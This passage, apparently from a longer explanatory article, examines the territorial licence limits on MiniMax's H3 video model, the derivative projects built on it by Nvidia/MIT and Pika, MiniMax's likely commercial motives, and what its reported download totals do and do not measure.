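Part of the difference comes from what each project distributes. A developer who distributes H3's weights, even in modified form, has to include MiniMax's licence. Sanfilippo's program contains no weights, so users must download them first. vra published the code of *mmh3turbo* under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use of that code but does not cover MiniMax's weights. Someone in Italy could freely study or improve either program but would still need a separate licence to make a clip with it.

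### Nvidia's and Pika's models

Two groups of American developers released work based on H3 within days of each other in late October. On 28 October a team of Nvidia and MIT researchers published Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, which regenerates a low-resolution draft much as MiniMax's unreleased 2K component does, but at up to 4K.

The team left H3's own weights unchanged and trained a LoRA, a small file of additional weights that adjusts how a model behaves. They combined it with adapters made by other developers, so the system needs only three steps. *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*, a column on the Chinese investment site 东方财富网, reports that in the team's measurements, the time to turn a five-second draft into 2K video on one Nvidia B200 processor fell from 87.26 seconds to 22.45. About a fifth of the saving came from a faster decoder, which converts the model's internal representation into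 visible frames. Decoding time fell from about 15 seconds to 1.6.

Pika, an American video company, released H3 Flex on 29 October. It first trained H3 further on its own collection of video and sound, then used distillation to cut the number of steps needed to generate a clip from 50 to six. It then trained the model to favour clips that score well for appearance, sharpness and how closely they follow the prompt. Users can guide a clip with up to 12 reference inputs. Pika published the result as adapters, so anyone who runs H3 Flex also needs MiniMax's H3 weights.

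Pika gave away part of its system and charges for the rest, much as MiniMax had done. H3 Flex makes video at 480p or 768p on the user's own machine, while higher resolutions require Pika's hosted API, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). The paid service can also split a soundtrack into dialogue, music and effects tracks.

The Nvidia team had MiniMax's authorisation, according to Zhidongxi's *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (2026), a Chinese trade report of 4 November. The report does not say whether Nvidia paid, what safeguards it promised or whether its permission extends to people who download the project. It is less clear whether Pika had authorisation, because the report mentions licensing by "Nvidia and other" projects without naming Pika. Pika's API documentation lists the original H3 with MiniMax as the provider, which suggests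 a business relationship. However, permission to sell access to a model need not include permission to modify it and publish the result.

### What the licensing suggests about MiniMax's motives

Zhidongxi describes the territorial limit as part of a business model in which free use attracts developers, while MiniMax keeps the right to make separate agreements with particular regions, large customers and companies that need custom work. A large company might pay for files it can already download to get clear commercial rights, technical support and some certainty that the arrangement will last. The article does not mention the Hollywood suit or regulation.

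This explains how MiniMax could profit from the exclusion but doesn't show that profit was the reason for it. Leiphone writes that small businesses using the text model M3 must notify MiniMax, and that this gives the company a list of possible customers. The application form for H3 asks for the applicant's company name, so it could serve the same purpose in the excluded countries.

MiniMax had reason to want business customers. Leiphone reports that businesses supplied 63.4% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 30.3%. But that period ended before H3 existed, and MiniMax has not published its income from H3 licences.

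Open-H3-Regenerate-2K is hard to reconcile with the idea that MiniMax excluded Americans mainly to make them use its API. MiniMax charges more for 2K video than for 768p, and the Nvidia team's project lets people produce 2K video themselves. MiniMax could have protected those sales by refusing the team permission, but it apparently granted it. It had already told a user in the Hugging Face discussion *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler* that it would release its own 2K component once the technology was stable.

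A broader commercial motive fits better. MiniMax may want as many people as possible to build on H3 and expect to earn money from the largest of them. Comfy gives a similar reason for selling licences, saying that companies that train open-weights models need income to pay for the next ones. Comfy's licences do not cover businesses that sell access to H3, so a hosting company would have to negotiate with MiniMax directly.

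Legal caution would also lead MiniMax to grant Nvidia a licence, because Nvidia is a large, identifiable company that can promise safeguards and pay if it breaks the promise. The licence fee and conditions are not public, but they would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the download figures count

Zhidongxi reported that H3 passed 24 million downloads and 300 public derivative models a little over three weeks after its release. On 6 December MiniMax announced 205 million downloads and 1,893 derived repositories at a partner event, according to 鞭牛士's *MiniMax闫俊杰：H3累计下载量破2亿次，近30天约26次/秒* (2026). MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said downloads had grown explosively over the previous two months and had averaged about 26 a second in the last 30 days. That rate amounts to about 67 million downloads in 30 days, a third of the total.

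These figures cannot be counts of users. The smallest working set of H3's files is 42.5 gigabytes, so 205 million complete copies would total about 8.7 billion gigabytes. Many of the downloads were probably single files, small adapters or repeated requests. For example, a company that rents servers by the hour may download the model again each time it starts one.

Willison's test shows how download totals can count one person more than once. To run one model on one laptop, he downloaded some files from MiniMax's repository and the compressed core network from PipeNetwork's. If MiniMax added up downloads across derived repositories, he would count at least twice. 鞭牛士 does not explain how the company reached its total or which download sites it included.

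ComfyUI Wiki reported on 30 August that people had downloaded H3 through Comfy nearly 20 million times. That would be most of the 24 million downloads that Zhidongxi reported for about the same date, but it is unclear whether the two figures were counted the same way.

The totals are even less useful for measuring use by country, because MiniMax published no geographical breakdown. Even a breakdown by internet address would be unreliable, since developers inside and outside the excluded countries can rent servers abroad. MiniMax also said that more than 100 universities and laboratories were using H3, but 鞭牛士's report does not include their names or locations.

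The named projects are better evidence of use in the excluded countries. Developers in California and Italy were working on H3, and at least one American team reportedly had permission to do so. These projects don't indicate how many less visible users there were, or how many of those had a separate licence.

### The licence in December

The four exclusions were still in force on 4 November, when Zhidongxi reported that anyone in the US, EU, UK or South Korea had to contact MiniMax separately. On 10 November MiniMax released H3-Image with the same exclusions. MiniMax had not announced a wider territory for H3 by 6 December, and 鞭牛士's account of that day's event mentions no such announcement. MiniMax had promised to announce any change publicly, so the territory was probably still the same as in August.

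Nvidia reportedly received authorisation, but no hobbyist appears to have described receiving a licence or being refused one. MiniMax does not appear to have answered the questions hobbyists raised about the form in August.

None of these accounts mentions MiniMax refusing an application, demanding the removal of a derivative model or taking action against a user. This is weak evidence that MiniMax tolerated use in the excluded countries, because the trade press was writing about H3's popularity, and a refusal or warning letter would normally be private. But MiniMax publicly celebrated the 1,893 derived repositories, which it probably would not have done if it regarded many of them as breaches.

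MiniMax had promised in August to keep reassessing the limits. It may have done so and decided that too little had changed, since the Hollywood suit was still pending. The standard licence stayed the same, but access grew through individual agreements and Comfy's paid licences. These gave a studio in Los Angeles more ways to get permission by December, while a hobbyist in Berlin could still ask only through the original form.
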